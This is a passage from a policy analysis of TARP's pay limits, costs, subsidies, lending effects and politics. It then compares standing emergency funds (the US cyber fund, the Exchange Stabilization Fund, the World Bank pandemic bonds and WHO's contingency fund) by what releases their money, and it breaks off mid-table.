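Lawson and Kulam report that the Bush administration had kept the limits on executives' pay narrow because it feared stricter ones would discourage banks from taking part. In February 2009 Congress tightened the limits in the economic stimulus law and applied the new rules to every recipient that still owed the Treasury anything. The contracts allowed this because each bank had agreed that the Treasury could amend the terms on its own to comply with later federal laws.

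The rules now banned most bonuses. A recipient could still pay them in restricted shares worth up to a third of an employee's total pay, but the employee could not fully own the shares until the company had repaid the government. The ban covered only the best-paid employee at a company that had taken less than $25 million, but it covered the five top executives and at least the next 20 highest earners at one that had taken $500 million or more. Congress exempted bonuses under written contracts signed by 11 February 2009. It also gave shareholders an advisory vote on pay and told the Treasury to review bonuses already paid.

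In the same law, Congress required the Treasury to accept repayment whenever a bank offered it, after consulting the bank's regulator, even if the bank had not replaced the money. The original terms had allowed a bank to repay within the first three years only if it raised new capital from investors.

The largest banks were the first to leave the program. Paulson's successor, Timothy Geithner, wrote in *Treasury Department Releases Text of Letter from Secretary Geithner to Hill Leadership* that by late 2009 the big banks that regulators had put through a "stress test" of their finances had raised over $110 billion from private investors, and that banks would soon have repaid $116 billion. Escaping the pay rules gave executives an obvious personal reason to repay early, but we can't tell from these totals how much it mattered. The timing also fits two other explanations: markets had recovered,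 which let strong banks raise capital more cheaply, and owing money to the government was embarrassing.

The totals also don't show whether the new rules deterred other banks from applying. The Treasury had committed nearly $240 billion to banks before Obama took office and only about $7 billion more by late 2009. Congress therefore avoided most of the harm that the Bush administration had feared, because it tightened the terms after the banks had joined. That may not work again, because banks' lawyers now know that Congress can rewrite a rescue after a bank has accepted it, so a fairly healthy bank might stay out in the next crisis.

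### Whether the oversight was worth its cost

In late 2008 the Treasury's small TARP office had to write regular reports, serve a board that met monthly, respond to GAO and answer the panel's questions. The work of GAO and the panel overlapped, since both were pressing the office about how banks used the money. The reporting also continued after most of the programme had wound down. Under the act, the Treasury must report every 30 days until it has sold its last asset, and by August 2014 only about $3 billion of its investments were still outstanding. One could fairly complain that the oversight had become too large for what remained of the programme, although the Treasury still had some $25 billion of housing money to pay out under existing contracts.

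The oversight did not noticeably slow the rescue, however. The Treasury made its largest purchases before any watchdog had reported, and it went on buying bank shares almost every week afterwards. Congress had also stated in the act that the administrative requirements were not meant to delay the start of the programme. Critics can still reasonably say that the watchdogs duplicated one another's work and took up officials' time.

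The January debate only partly supports the argument that Congress would not have released the second half of the money without the watchdogs. The senators who quoted them were mostly trying to block the release. Christopher Bond cited GAO and the panel against it, and Vitter read out the panel's complaint that it "still does not know what the banks are doing with taxpayer money."

But the criticism also gave the new administration specific problems to fix. Summers wrote that he was responding partly to the panel's recommendations, and several of his promises, such as regular figures on lending and more help with foreclosures, matched what the panel had asked for. These promises helped to win over senators who disliked how Paulson had used the first half of the money. Congress had an occasion to demand them because the money came in instalments.

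The change of president probably mattered more than either. Webb trusted Obama's guarantees but not Bush's record, and Senate Majority Leader Harry Reid closed the debate by asking colleagues to trust Obama. If Bush had asked for the second half in November, when Treasury officials doubted that Congress would agree, he would have faced the same rules with much less goodwill. He could still have vetoed a resolution of disapproval and taken the money if a third of either chamber had supported him.

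## What the programme cost, what it achieved and how the public judged it

TARP ended in September 2023, when the Treasury got back the last of its investments. It had paid out $444 billion, and the Congressional Budget Office (2024) put the final cost to the government at $31 billion, down from the $356 billion it had expected in March 2009. The bank rescue was unpopular despite its low cost. By 2012 more than half of Americans polled thought the loans to banks had been wrong, and Congress had already closed the fund to new uses.

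### The final accounts

The table divides the money by recipient, in billions of dollars. The middle column comes from the Congressional Research Service and the others from the Congressional Budget Office. Some totals differ because of rounding.

| Recipient | Paid out | Cash received by August 2014 | Final net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 245 | 275 | Gain of 24 |
| AIG | 68 | 55 | 15 |
| Car industry | 80 | 69 | 12 |
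| Credit markets | 19 | 24 | Gain of 3 |
| Homeowners | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 444 | 422 | 31 |

The banks returned about $30 billion more than they received, but the official gain is $24 billion, mainly because the Congressional Budget Office counts a dollar repaid in 2012 as worth less than a dollar paid out in 2008.

The AIG figure depends on which part of the government's rescue is counted. The Treasury also received $17.5 billion from selling AIG shares that it had not bought with TARP money. GAO reports that the Treasury made a small gain on AIG when those shares are included. However, the accounts leave out $2.1 billion that the Treasury spent on running TARP.

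The housing programmes had the largest net cost because the Treasury gave the money as grants. They helped more than 3.3 million homeowners, according to GAO. Members of Congress had pressed hard for this help in 2008, so its cost is weak evidence that the fund failed.

### Why a profit can hide a subsidy

The gain on bank shares does not account for the risk taxpayers took, so it does not prove that they did well, although bankers have often cited it as proof. Suppose the Treasury invests $100 in a bank and will get back $110 if the financial system recovers but only $40 if it collapses. If the chance of recovery is four in five, the investment is worth $96 on average. The Treasury has overpaid, yet it will most likely report a profit of $10. A private investor would probably offer less than $96, because the loss would come in a depression, when money is hardest to replace.

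EESA required the official cost estimates to allow for this risk. *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions* (Calomiris and Khan, 2015) reports that the Congressional Budget Office, on that basis, estimated a subsidy of $64 billion in the first $247 billion paid to banks. The oversight panel's estimate was $78 billion, but it also covered AIG. Both figures measured the subsidy when the Treasury made the deals, and the official estimates fell as banks repaid.

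Flanagan and Purnanandam, in *Did Banks Pay Fair Returns to Taxpayers on TARP?* (2024), compared the Treasury's return with what private investors earned on the same banks. Many large banks already had preferred shares on the market that carried the same claim on the bank's money as the Treasury's shares. The Treasury earned 11 percent a year on 20 of the largest recipients, which took about 80 percent of the money. Investors who held those banks' existing preferred shares over the same dates earned 39 percent. The Treasury did worse at 19 of the 20 banks. Flanagan and Purnanandam then used an index of preferred shares to cover all the recipients and estimated a total subsidy of $54 billion.

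That figure may be too high. Investors could earn 39 percent because they bought at panic prices, and the Treasury could not have bought $205 billion of shares without driving those prices up. Later government support also helped the shares recover. But the gap is so wide that even a much lower benchmark would show a subsidy.

Congress slightly increased the subsidy in February 2009 by letting banks repay early. By the time they did, the Treasury's shares were paying 5 percent, while investors were accepting about 4 percent on similar shares. The Treasury sold the shares back to the banks at face value, which Flanagan and Purnanandam estimate cost taxpayers about $2 billion.

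### Whether the rescue created value

A subsidy may be worth paying if it prevents a larger loss. Zingales, who had criticised the Treasury's original plan, and his Chicago colleague Pietro Veronesi compared the rescue's benefits with its cost. On 3 November 2008, *Paulson's Gift* (Veronesi and Zingales, 2008) estimated that the rescue had raised the value of the banks' shares and debts by $133 billion, at a cost to taxpayers of $112 billion to $135 billion. It concluded that, leaving aside effects on the wider financial system, the rescue had created no value. Thirteen months later, Veronesi and Zingales (2009) found almost the same gain, $130 billion, but a cost of only $21 billion to $44 billion. On the new figures, the rescue had created at least $86 billion of value.

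They looked at ten large banks between Friday 10 October and Tuesday 14 October 2008, just before and after the announcement. Bank bonds trade too rarely to give good prices, so they used the prices of credit default swaps, which insure a lender against a borrower's default. Cheaper insurance means the debt has become safer and more valuable. To remove changes that affected all financial companies, they subtracted the change at GE Capital, the largest non-bank finance company.

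Nearly all the gain went to the banks' lenders. The banks' debt rose in value by $119 billion, while their ordinary shares lost about $3 billion after allowing for market movements. Lenders to Citigroup and the three former investment banks gained the most. JPMorgan's shareholders lost, perhaps because the bank was healthy and could otherwise have profited from its rivals' weakness.

Veronesi and Zingales also tested whether the plan had stopped a run. They compared each bank's chance of defaulting within a year with its chance of defaulting in the second year if it survived the first. The first-year chance is normally lower. If it is higher, investors probably fear that the bank's lenders are about to withdraw their money. The banks with the clearest sign of a run gained the most from the announcement, although the swap data covered only eight banks.

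These results support the Treasury's switch from buying mortgage assets to buying bank shares. Veronesi and Zingales calculated that asset purchases would have been a worse way to achieve the same fall in default risk, whether the Treasury paid market prices or 20 percent more. They ranked only one alternative above the share purchases, a swap of bank debt for shares. Zingales was not a neutral judge of that option, because he had proposed such a swap in September 2008.

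However, the study cannot separate the effect of TARP from that of the FDIC's guarantee of new bank debt, which the government announced at the same time. Veronesi and Zingales treat the two as one plan and count the cost of both. The Fed also announced details of its support for commercial paper that day. Subtracting GE Capital's change probably removes some of the Fed's effect, but it also removes any benefit that the bank rescue brought to GE Capital. The $130 billion therefore covers only what banks gained relative to other companies and leaves out any benefit the plan had for firms outside banking.

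Calomiris and Khan think the study understates the cost. In their view, the government had in effect promised to keep Citigroup alive whatever happened, and investors could partly foresee the later rescues. They accept that markets improved after October 2008. The gap between three-month interest rates on loans between banks and on Treasury bills, a common measure of banks' distrust of each other, fell by 4.34 percentage points by the end of September 2009. But they conclude that nobody has credibly measured TARP's separate benefit, because the Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC were all acting at once.

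The fund probably also helped without paying anything out. In the spring of 2009, regulators tested whether the 19 largest banks could survive a deeper recession and found that ten needed a combined $75 billion or so in additional capital. Bad results could have started another panic, but the Treasury had promised to supply whatever capital a bank could not raise privately within six months. It never had to spend money under this promise. Calomiris and Khan argue that the backstop made the tests more believable, because regulators could admit that a bank was weak without exposing it to a run.

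### What the banks did with the money

The Treasury wanted the banks to lend more, but it is hard to measure whether they did because the banks that got money already differed from the others. Healthy banks could stay out, and regulators turned away very weak ones. Demand for loans also varied between regions, so if aided banks lent less than others, their customers may have wanted fewer loans.

Li (2013), in *TARP funds distribution and bank loan supply*, avoided this problem by using banks' political connections, which made them more likely to receive TARP money. If the connections had no other effect on lending, any extra lending linked to them must come from the money. Li found no link between connections and loan growth before TARP, which supports this assumption.

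Li estimated that each TARP dollar led to $2.54 of extra loans between the autumn of 2008 and the summer of 2009, or $404 billion in all. A bank normally makes about $8 of loans for each dollar of capital, so the banks used about a third of the new capital for lending and kept the rest as a cushion. A bigger cushion was also one of the programme's aims, though critics accused the banks of hoarding public money.

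Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura's *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (2012) reached a less favourable result. They compared banks that the government had approved for aid with similar banks that it had refused, using data on nearly all American mortgage applications from 2006 to 2010 to see which ones each bank accepted. The approved banks did not lend significantly more, but they made riskier loans. They became 4.9 percentage points more likely than refused banks to accept applicants seeking large loans relative to their income.

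The approved banks also bought riskier securities. Their ratio of capital to assets rose by 13.6 percent compared with refused banks, but their estimated risk of default rose by 21.4 percent. Regulators could miss the added risk because their ratios gave the same weight to safer and riskier loans of the same type.

Some banks that won approval but never took the money increased their risks by a similar amount, which suggests that the cash was not the cause. Banks and their lenders probably took approval as a sign that the government would protect them again, which is the moral hazard that critics of bailouts fear. But approval was not random, so the approved banks might have become riskier anyway. To address this, Duchin and Sosyura also matched banks by financial condition and used political connections much as Li did.

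The two studies therefore share a weakness, since a bank with political connections in Washington may take more risks because it expects to be rescued, even if it never receives any aid. Li's check on earlier years might not detect this, because connections may start to matter only when a rescue is on offer. The studies also measured different things. Li looked at total lending, including by banks without publicly traded shares, and found little evidence that aided banks' loans went bad more often.

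A later study, *TARP from the Banks' Perspective*, drew on what managers of 120 listed banks told investors in conference calls. Banks that said they would lend out their TARP money did not increase lending more than other banks, partly because demand for loans was weak. The study also cites economist Ryan Taliaferro's estimate that banks used only 13 cents of each TARP dollar to support new loans. At Li's ratio of eight to one, even 13 cents would support about a dollar of lending. TARP therefore probably increased lending, but perhaps by less than half as much as Li thought.

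Comparing banks that received TARP money with banks that did not removes most of the effect of the Fed's measures, which helped both groups. The effect of the FDIC's guarantee is harder to remove because the guarantee was worth more to banks that relied on bond investors. These comparisons also miss any benefit that TARP brought to every bank by calming the panic, so a small measured effect on lending does not show that the rescue failed.

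### Friends in Washington

The political connections that made the studies of lending possible are also evidence that the Treasury did not distribute the money entirely on merit. The government did not publish the names of rejected applicants, so Duchin and Sosyura (2011), in *The Politics of Government Investment*, used company filings and press releases to trace the applications of 537 listed financial firms. They left out the first large investments and controlled for firms' size and financial health.

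A firm was 9.1 percentage points more likely to win approval if it had a director who worked or had worked at the Treasury or a banking regulator, and 6.3 points more likely if it was headquartered in the district of a House member on a key finance committee. Spending on lobbying and campaign contributions was also associated with higher approval rates.

Connected firms might have had some other quality that regulators valued. Duchin and Sosyura tested this by looking at connections that should not have helped, such as a former regulator who had already left the board or donations to candidates who lost, and found that these made little difference.

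After the aid, the well-connected banks' share prices and profits did worse than those of the others, although the two groups had performed similarly before it. This makes favouritism a more likely explanation than the possibility that connected banks could give officials better information about their prospects, in which case they should have done at least as well as the others. The study does not show that any particular official broke a rule.

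Haste may have made favouritism easier. According to Calomiris and Khan, GAO later reviewed 567 approved applications and found that 66 came from banks with clear signs of weakness. Of those banks, 39 percent missed at least one dividend payment to the Treasury, compared with 20 percent of all recipients. The Fed's inspector general found that detailed written procedures would have made the reviews more consistent. Officials could have drafted those procedures before the crisis.

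### Designing the aid in advance

Calomiris and Khan recommend that the country agree on how to help banks before the next crisis, when there is time to debate what the help should cost and who should pay for it. In September 2008 Calomiris suggested to a senior congressional aide that Congress invite independent economists to discuss the plan. The aide explained that, with an election near, the Democratic leaders did not want testimony that would put them "on the spot." The aide said that they had serious doubts about asset purchases but that it was safer to let Paulson take responsibility.

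Calomiris and Khan think several conditions that made the rescue easier to defend also made it less effective. The warrants left private investors a smaller share of any recovery, which discouraged them from buying new bank shares. They would have lowered the Treasury's dividend for banks that raised private capital. They also cite evidence that the pay limits made banks with highly paid executives more reluctant to take the money, so the limits probably kept some banks out of the programme.

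Calomiris and Khan would have banned dividends to ordinary shareholders. The Treasury allowed them, partly to attract healthy banks to the programme and so hide which banks were weak. Calomiris and Khan argue that investors could already tell them apart. At the end of 2008, Citigroup's shares were worth only about 2 percent of its assets, while JPMorgan's ratio was several times higher.

But planning ahead would not remove the political obstacles. Voters who resent bankers in a crisis may resent them almost as much in a calm year, and banks would have more time to lobby over the terms. Calomiris and Khan's preferred remedies would also have required open subsidies, which politicians rejected in 2009 even though some might have cost taxpayers less. Early debate could produce better rules and show how much help voters will accept, which might be very little.

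### Public opinion

Americans supported the rescue at first. In a poll on 19–22 September 2008, the Pew Research Center (2008) found that 57 percent thought the government was right to invest billions to keep financial institutions secure, and 30 percent thought it was wrong. A week later, Pew's *Small Plurality Backs Bailout Plan* (2008) reported that support had fallen to 45 percent, with 38 percent opposed, and that 61 percent said they felt angry about the idea.

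That fall in support came before the Treasury had announced that it would buy bank shares, so the switch cannot explain it. Support did not collapse soon after the announcement either. *Bailing out Banks* (Heimlich, 2009) reported that in March 2009, 48 percent still thought it right to spend billions on financial institutions and 40 percent thought it wrong. Opinion turned clearly negative over the following year. By February 2012, 39 percent called the loans to banks right and 52 percent called them wrong, almost the same as two years earlier (Pew Research Center, 2012). The questions varied a little, but the timing suggests that most people objected to rescuing banks at all, or to what bankers did afterwards, more than to the change of method, although senators such as Coburn and Webb did object to the change.

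Many people also doubted that TARP had worked. In spring 2010, 49 percent said it had not helped prevent a worse crisis and 42 percent said it had (Pew Research Center's *Beneficial Bailouts?* (2010)). The economist Hoffman called it "one of the most hated, misunderstood, and effective policies" in modern economic history in *The Political Economy of TARP* (2012). Another Pew poll is good evidence that it was misunderstood, since 47 percent thought President Obama had signed TARP into law and only 34 percent correctly named the Bush administration (RTTNews' *Poll Shows Nearly Half Of Americans Think Obama Enacted TARP*).

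The rescue of the carmakers, by contrast, became more popular. The share of people who said that lending to GM and Chrysler was mostly good for the economy rose from 37 percent in October 2009 to 56 percent in February 2012, according to UPI (2012). Yet the government lost $12 billion on the car industry, while it made money on the banks.

In *To the Edge* (2015), the political scientist Philip Wallach distinguishes legality (whether officials have the authority to act) from legitimacy (whether the public accepts their use of power as rightful). The Treasury had clear authority to buy bank shares and doubtful authority to lend to carmakers, but the public came to approve of the car loans and not the bank rescue.

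Ideas of fairness probably explain much of this. By March 2009, 75 percent of Americans blamed the banks' problems on their managers' decisions, according to CBS News. Yet most of the banks that took TARP money survived with their shareholders still in place. GM and Chrysler, by contrast, went through bankruptcy, and voters could see the factories and jobs that the loans had helped to keep.

Some politicians were hurt politically by voting for EESA. In May 2010 Utah Republicans denied renomination to Senator Robert Bennett, who had voted for it, and some delegates at the convention chanted "TARP". Conservatives also disliked his work on health care, so his defeat does not show how much the vote hurt him, but any legislator considering another rescue fund would have noticed it.

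### The cutback of 2010

Two months later Congress cut TARP back through the Dodd-Frank Act, a large reform of financial regulation. The act lowered TARP's ceiling to $475 billion, ended the reuse of repaid money and barred any programme that the Treasury had not started by 25 June 2010. By then the Congressional Budget Office had cut its estimate of TARP's cost to $109 billion, less than a third of its estimate a year earlier, but the improved finances had not increased trust in the Treasury.

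The cut had little effect on the rescue. The authority to make new purchases was due to expire that October anyway, and the Treasury eventually spent less than the new ceiling. Members also had a reason to end TARP early because they could count the savings towards the cost of the reform. These facts weaken the vote as evidence of public anger.

Dodd-Frank also placed a lasting limit on the Fed's power to lend to troubled firms. Calomiris and Khan thought this limit reasonable, because elected politicians should decide who receives public money. But it left the government with fewer ways to act before Congress could vote, which they argued made advance planning more necessary.

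Despite the anger over TARP, Congress could still create an emergency fund quickly. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, it authorised the Treasury to provide up to $500 billion in loans, guarantees and investments, and no senator voted against the bill. But the Treasury again had to ask for the money while markets were falling.

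## What unlocks a standing fund: four existing examples

A standing fund spares officials from asking for money during a crisis, but its founders must choose what releases the money. This can be a formal declaration, an official's judgement or a formula. All three have been tried, with different failures. An American fund for cyberattacks spent nothing in its first four budget years. Treasury secretaries have used another American fund in ways that Congress opposed. The World Bank's pandemic insurance took about four months to pay for COVID-19. The World Health Organization's emergency fund often releases money within a day but is short of money.

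### The cyber fund's idle millions

Congress created the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund in November 2021 to help public bodies and companies recover from serious cyberattacks. The idea caused little controversy, and the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs approved the bill by voice vote on 12 May 2021. That day, Colonial Pipeline restarted a fuel pipeline it had shut after a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. According to the committee's report, *Cyber Response and Recovery Act* (2022), the Department of Homeland Security had already been advising victims but needed more powers and money to help them.

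The secretary of Homeland Security opens the fund by declaring a "significant incident", and the U.S. Code forbids the secretary to delegate that decision. The secretary must first consult the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The secretary must then determine that a specific significant incident has happened or is likely to happen imminently, and that other available resources are probably insufficient to deal with it.

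Under the U.S. Code, an incident is significant if it causes, or is likely to cause, demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, health or safety. Unlike some recent AI bills, the law sets no minimum figure for the damage.

After a declaration, the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can use the money to hunt for intruders, analyse malicious software and protect networks. It can also give grants to public or private victims for new hardware, software and contract staff. A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the secretary can renew it.

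Congress required more reporting than it did under TARP. The secretary must notify the relevant committees immediately and justify the claim that other resources are not enough. The declaration must appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, within 72 hours, and a report on the spending and its effects must follow within 180 days. Every recipient must report exactly how it used the money, which the Treasury's standard contract did not require of banks in 2008.

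Congress authorised $20 million a year for the fund for budget years 2022 to 2028, or $140 million in all (U.S. Code), but appropriated $100 million, in five yearly instalments that ended in 2026. The department's inspector general receives $50,000 of each instalment, according to OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund*, a page on a site that publishes the White House budget office's spending approvals. That leaves $99.75 million for the fund itself.

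CISA had committed none of this by the end of September 2025. OMB (2025), the budget office's record, shows that the whole 2023 instalment carried over into the 2026 budget year, and OpenOMB shows the same for the 2022 money. The president's budget of April 2026 lists $80 million unspent at the end of the 2025 budget year (White House (2026)). So very probably no secretary had declared an incident by then, because a declaration includes a finding that the other resources are not enough.

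The position in 2026 is less certain. The budget forecast that CISA would commit $20 million that year, but the law allows some spending without a declaration. The budget requested no new money for 2027 and projected that $80 million would still be uncommitted at the end of that year. The money lapses on 30 September 2028, and the secretary's powers under the law end six weeks later.

Serious attacks occurred while the money went unused. In 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments. *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland?* (Ihme, Boling and colleagues, 2025) compares the response to this attack with the responses to Colonial Pipeline and Russia's infiltration of the software company SolarWinds. All three had effects across the country, but officials treated only SolarWinds as "significant" under a 2016 presidential directive,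 which defines the word almost exactly as the fund's law does. The directive governs how agencies coordinate, not the fund, and only the Change Healthcare attack came after the fund existed. Still, the comparison suggests that officials don't readily apply the label, even when the law defines it broadly.

The test of insufficient resources is probably harder to meet. CISA had more than $2 billion for its operations in 2025, so a secretary could usually find a few million dollars without the fund. Large companies can also hire their own experts, as Colonial Pipeline did within a day. And few secretaries would want to tell Congress that their department's resources are insufficient, which the declaration requires.

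These obstacles do not explain why CISA had spent nothing on preparation, because the secretary can use the fund to sign standby contracts with private cybersecurity firms before any incident, without a declaration. The budget office locked the 2023 instalment until five business days after the department submitted a final plan for running the fund (OpenOMB). But by September 2025 the approvals no longer included that condition, and the money was still unused.

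A fund can be useful even if no one spends it. Paulson hoped that his July 2008 power over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would calm lenders without any spending. But a fund for repairs doesn't deter hackers, so the cyber fund is useful only if CISA spends the money or prepares to spend it. The agency has also lost about a third of its employees, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*, so it has fewer people to do either or to direct contractors.

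### A fund the Treasury can use without asking

The Treasury has to meet hardly any conditions to use the Exchange Stabilization Fund. Congress created the fund in 1934, with $2 billion from the devaluation of the dollar, so the Treasury could defend the dollar's exchange rate. The fund keeps what it earns and does not depend on yearly appropriations.

In 1976, when the dollar no longer had a fixed value, Congress removed the fund's original purpose from the law. With the president's approval, the secretary can now deal in gold, foreign currency and "other instruments of credit and securities", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund* (2026). The secretary does not have to declare an emergency or show that other money has run out. If a loan will last more than six months, the president must notify Congress that "unique or exigent circumstances"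 exist, but Congress doesn't vote on the loan.

In February 2026 the fund held $27.8 billion in Treasury securities and foreign currency. It also held about $175 billion in special drawing rights, a reserve asset created by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The Treasury would have to exchange these rights for dollars before spending the money.

The fund's largest loan to a foreign government, after adjusting for inflation, went to Mexico in 1995. Mexico had devalued the peso in December 1994 and was running out of dollars. President Clinton asked Congress to approve $40 billion in loan guarantees. When it became clear that the request would not pass, he announced on 31 January that the Exchange Stabilization Fund would supply up to $20 billion instead. Mexico repaid the money early. Like President Bush with the carmakers in 2008, Clinton used an existing fund to do what Congress would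 not approve.

The guarantee for money market funds in September 2008 was further from the fund's original purpose, since it involved no foreign government or currency. The Treasury argued that protecting these savings would protect the value of the dollar. The guarantee came three days after the first large money market fund got into trouble. By the time it expired a year later, the Treasury had collected $1.2 billion in fees and paid out nothing.

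Congress nevertheless barred the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund this way again. Section 131 of EESA, which became law two weeks after the announcement, imposed the ban and required the Treasury to reimburse the fund for any money the guarantee used. The ban made sense in principle, because a secretary had put public money behind a whole industry without a vote. But it also removed the quickest tool the Treasury had used that month. When the pandemic frightened investors in March 2020, Congress had to pass a temporary exception before the Treasury could offer such a guarantee, but the Treasury never offered one.

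Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the fund for Argentina in 2025. In mid-September, before legislative elections on 26 October, Argentina's central bank sold more than $1.1 billion of foreign currency in three days to support the peso. Bessent raised the idea of a rescue the following week (Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Puts US Money at Risk in $20 Billion Argentina Backstop* (2025)). On 9 October, about 20 days after the central bank's heavy selling, he announced that the Treasury had already bought pesos and would offer a $20 billion swap line, which would let Argentina exchange pesos for dollars and reverse the exchange later. He wrote that "only the United States can act swiftly" (TribLive).

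Bessent described the problem as "a moment of acute illiquidity" (Fortune, 2025), which suggests he thought Argentina was solvent. That was open to dispute, because Argentina had defaulted nine times and its central bank's foreign currency holdings were largely offset by what the bank owed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Financial Support to Argentina* (2025) adds that Argentina's earlier crises had not generally spread to the United States. Under the fund's law, Bessent needed only the president's approval.

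Argentina drew $2.5 billion of its credit line in October and repaid it in December. Critics objected mostly to the purpose and the secrecy. President Trump appeared to make the support conditional on a good election result for President Javier Milei's party. Neither government published the terms, and lawmakers complained in a letter to Bessent on 17 December 2025 that the Treasury had still not shared them with their committees (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2025). Mexico's credit line in 1995 had carried substantial conditions, according to Oxford Analytica.

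The rescue came during a government shutdown, which made matters worse. Many federal programmes had stopped because Congress had not passed their appropriations, but the Exchange Stabilization Fund didn't need an appropriation. House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025) wrote to Bessent on 20 October that the rescue raised "profound questions about the legality, transparency, and prudence" of his decision.

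The legal objection looks weak, because the law expressly allows the fund to buy foreign currency. The money market guarantee stretched the law much further and worked much better. Legal scope is therefore a poor guide to whether legislators will accept a use of the fund. In 2008 they let the guarantee run but barred any secretary from repeating it. In 2025 some introduced bills to stop the support for Argentina or redirect the money to domestic causes. Congress mostly learns what the secretary has done from monthly and annual reports, and by April 2026 the Treasury had not published the audited report due for 2025.

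### A payment formula for pandemics

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility was designed to take such decisions away from officials. The bank launched it in 2016 for the world's poorest countries, after money had arrived slowly during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. A steering body could release grants from the facility's cash window, while its insurance window paid out by formula.

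The insurance came mainly from catastrophe bonds, which paid investors interest that donor countries helped to fund. Investors would get all their money back unless a qualifying outbreak occurred before July 2020, in which case they would lose some or all of it and the facility would spend what they lost. They would hardly have accepted these terms if an official could take their money on his own judgement, so the bonds needed conditions that an outsider could check.

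The bank bought $425 million of cover in two classes. Class A, worth $275 million, was mainly for influenza but would pay 16.67 percent of its value for a coronavirus. Class B, worth $150 million, covered several other diseases, including Ebola, and would pay in full for a coronavirus. The most that COVID-19 could bring in was therefore:

0.1667 × $275 million + $150 million = about $195.84 million

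The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus payment. Some applied to both the poorest countries and the middle-income countries that borrow from the bank:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There were at least 250 cases, counted over a rolling period, and laboratories had confirmed more than 20 percent of all cases.
- At least 250 people had died in the countries that borrow from the bank.
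- The outbreak had reached more than one country, with at least 20 deaths in each.
- Cases in the borrowing countries were growing exponentially.

A company called AIR Worldwide checked the figures. The table counts days from 31 December 2019, the start of the outbreak according to Euromoney's *Poorest countries finally set to get World Bank pandemic bond funds*.

| Date in 2020 | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
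| 24 March | 84 | The 12-week wait ends |
| 31 March | 91 | Cases first meet the growth condition |
| 17 April | 108 | AIR Worldwide reports that all conditions are met |
| 27 April | 118 | The steering body divides the money among 64 countries |
| 15 May | 136 | Scheduled payout from the bonds |
| 30 September | 274 | All the money has reached the recipients |

On 27 April the bank said it would start distributing the money "as soon as next week" (PRI (2020)). The first payment therefore came more than four months after the outbreak began.

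The rules caused much of the delay. China borrows from the bank as a middle-income country, so its deaths counted, and it had reported more than 250 by early February. The facility still had to wait until late March for the 12 weeks to pass. The growth test then added more time, because AIR Worldwide also needed the following week's figures to judge one week's growth, and it reported three days after that. Cases were growing exponentially by 31 March, but nobody could officially act on this until mid-April.

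Disaster-aid specialists harshly criticised the delay, according to ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020). The bank replied that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62 percent of the world total, when the conditions were met. For them, the money came fairly early in the pandemic. This is a reasonable defence, although countries with few tests were bound to report few cases. But the formula required cases to be multiplying already, and money for containment is most useful before that happens.

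The payout was also small, averaging about $3 million for each of 64 countries, with a ceiling of $15 million. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, and the insurance paid out nearly twice that, though it would have paid nothing if no pandemic had come before the bonds matured. An earlier or looser trigger would have helped the recipients, but investors would have charged more for the extra risk.

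Ebola exposed a different weakness. The Democratic Republic of Congo had two outbreaks in 2018 and 2019, the second of which killed more than 2,000 people. The insurance window paid nothing for either, because it was meant for outbreaks that crossed borders and almost all the deaths were in Congo. The cash window paid $11.4 million for the first outbreak and $50 million for the second.

The two windows belonged to the same facility and served the same countries, so they are useful for comparing triggers. The cash window paid out within days of the steering body approving a grant. Only the donors (Australia, Germany and Japan) could vote, so a few officials could judge that an outbreak deserved help even if it did not meet the insurance window's terms. But they had much less money to give, and their approval was as uncertain as any other political decision. The bank did not renew the insurance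 after July 2020 and closed the whole facility in April 2021.

### WHO's first few hundred thousand dollars

The World Health Organization (WHO) relies on judgement throughout, but usually for much smaller sums. Its officials often respond within 24 hours, according to WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE)*. After earthquakes struck Myanmar in March 2025, WHO released $5 million and sent nearly three tonnes of medical supplies within 24 hours (WHO's *Impact in 2025*).

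The fund's response to a 2026 Ebola outbreak shows that it can act before a formal declaration. On 15 May WHO released $500,000 for work in the Democratic Republic of Congo, including laboratory tests, treatment and the search for new cases. The epidemic was declared a global emergency two days later. On 19 May WHO released another $3.4 million, this time for Uganda as well.

WHO also pays to find out whether there is an emergency. On 2 May it released $50,000 to investigate an undiagnosed respiratory illness in Cape Verde. Neither the cyber fund nor the pandemic insurance could easily have paid for that, because the cyber fund requires the secretary of Homeland Security to identify a specific significant incident, and the insurance required hundreds of deaths.

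A small first payment makes it easier for WHO to pay early, because it can afford to be wrong about $50,000. Suppose only one alarm in ten turns out to be serious. At $50,000 per alarm, WHO spends $500,000 to respond early to the serious one. At $20 million per alarm, it would spend $200 million, and its officials would understandably wait for better evidence.

But the fund relies on voluntary contributions and often has too little to spend. In 2025 WHO released nearly $30 million for 24 emergencies, or about $1.25 million each, and received only $10.6 million in contributions (WHO's *Contingency fund for emergencies*). In the first half of 2026 donors gave or pledged more than $17 million and WHO released just over $10 million, yet WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies* (2026) still calls the balance "critically low". When the balance is low, officials have to consider whether to save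 money for an outbreak that may need it more next month, which makes the fund somewhat slower.

### Declaration, discretion or formula

The times in the table are measured from different points. The pandemic figure counts from the start of the outbreak and the Argentine figure from the central bank's heavy selling, while WHO's 24 hours probably runs from when its officials learn of an emergency.

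| Fund | Who or what opens it | Time to first payment | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Response and Recovery Fund | Declaration by the secretary of Homeland Security | Nothing spent by September 2025 | Never used |
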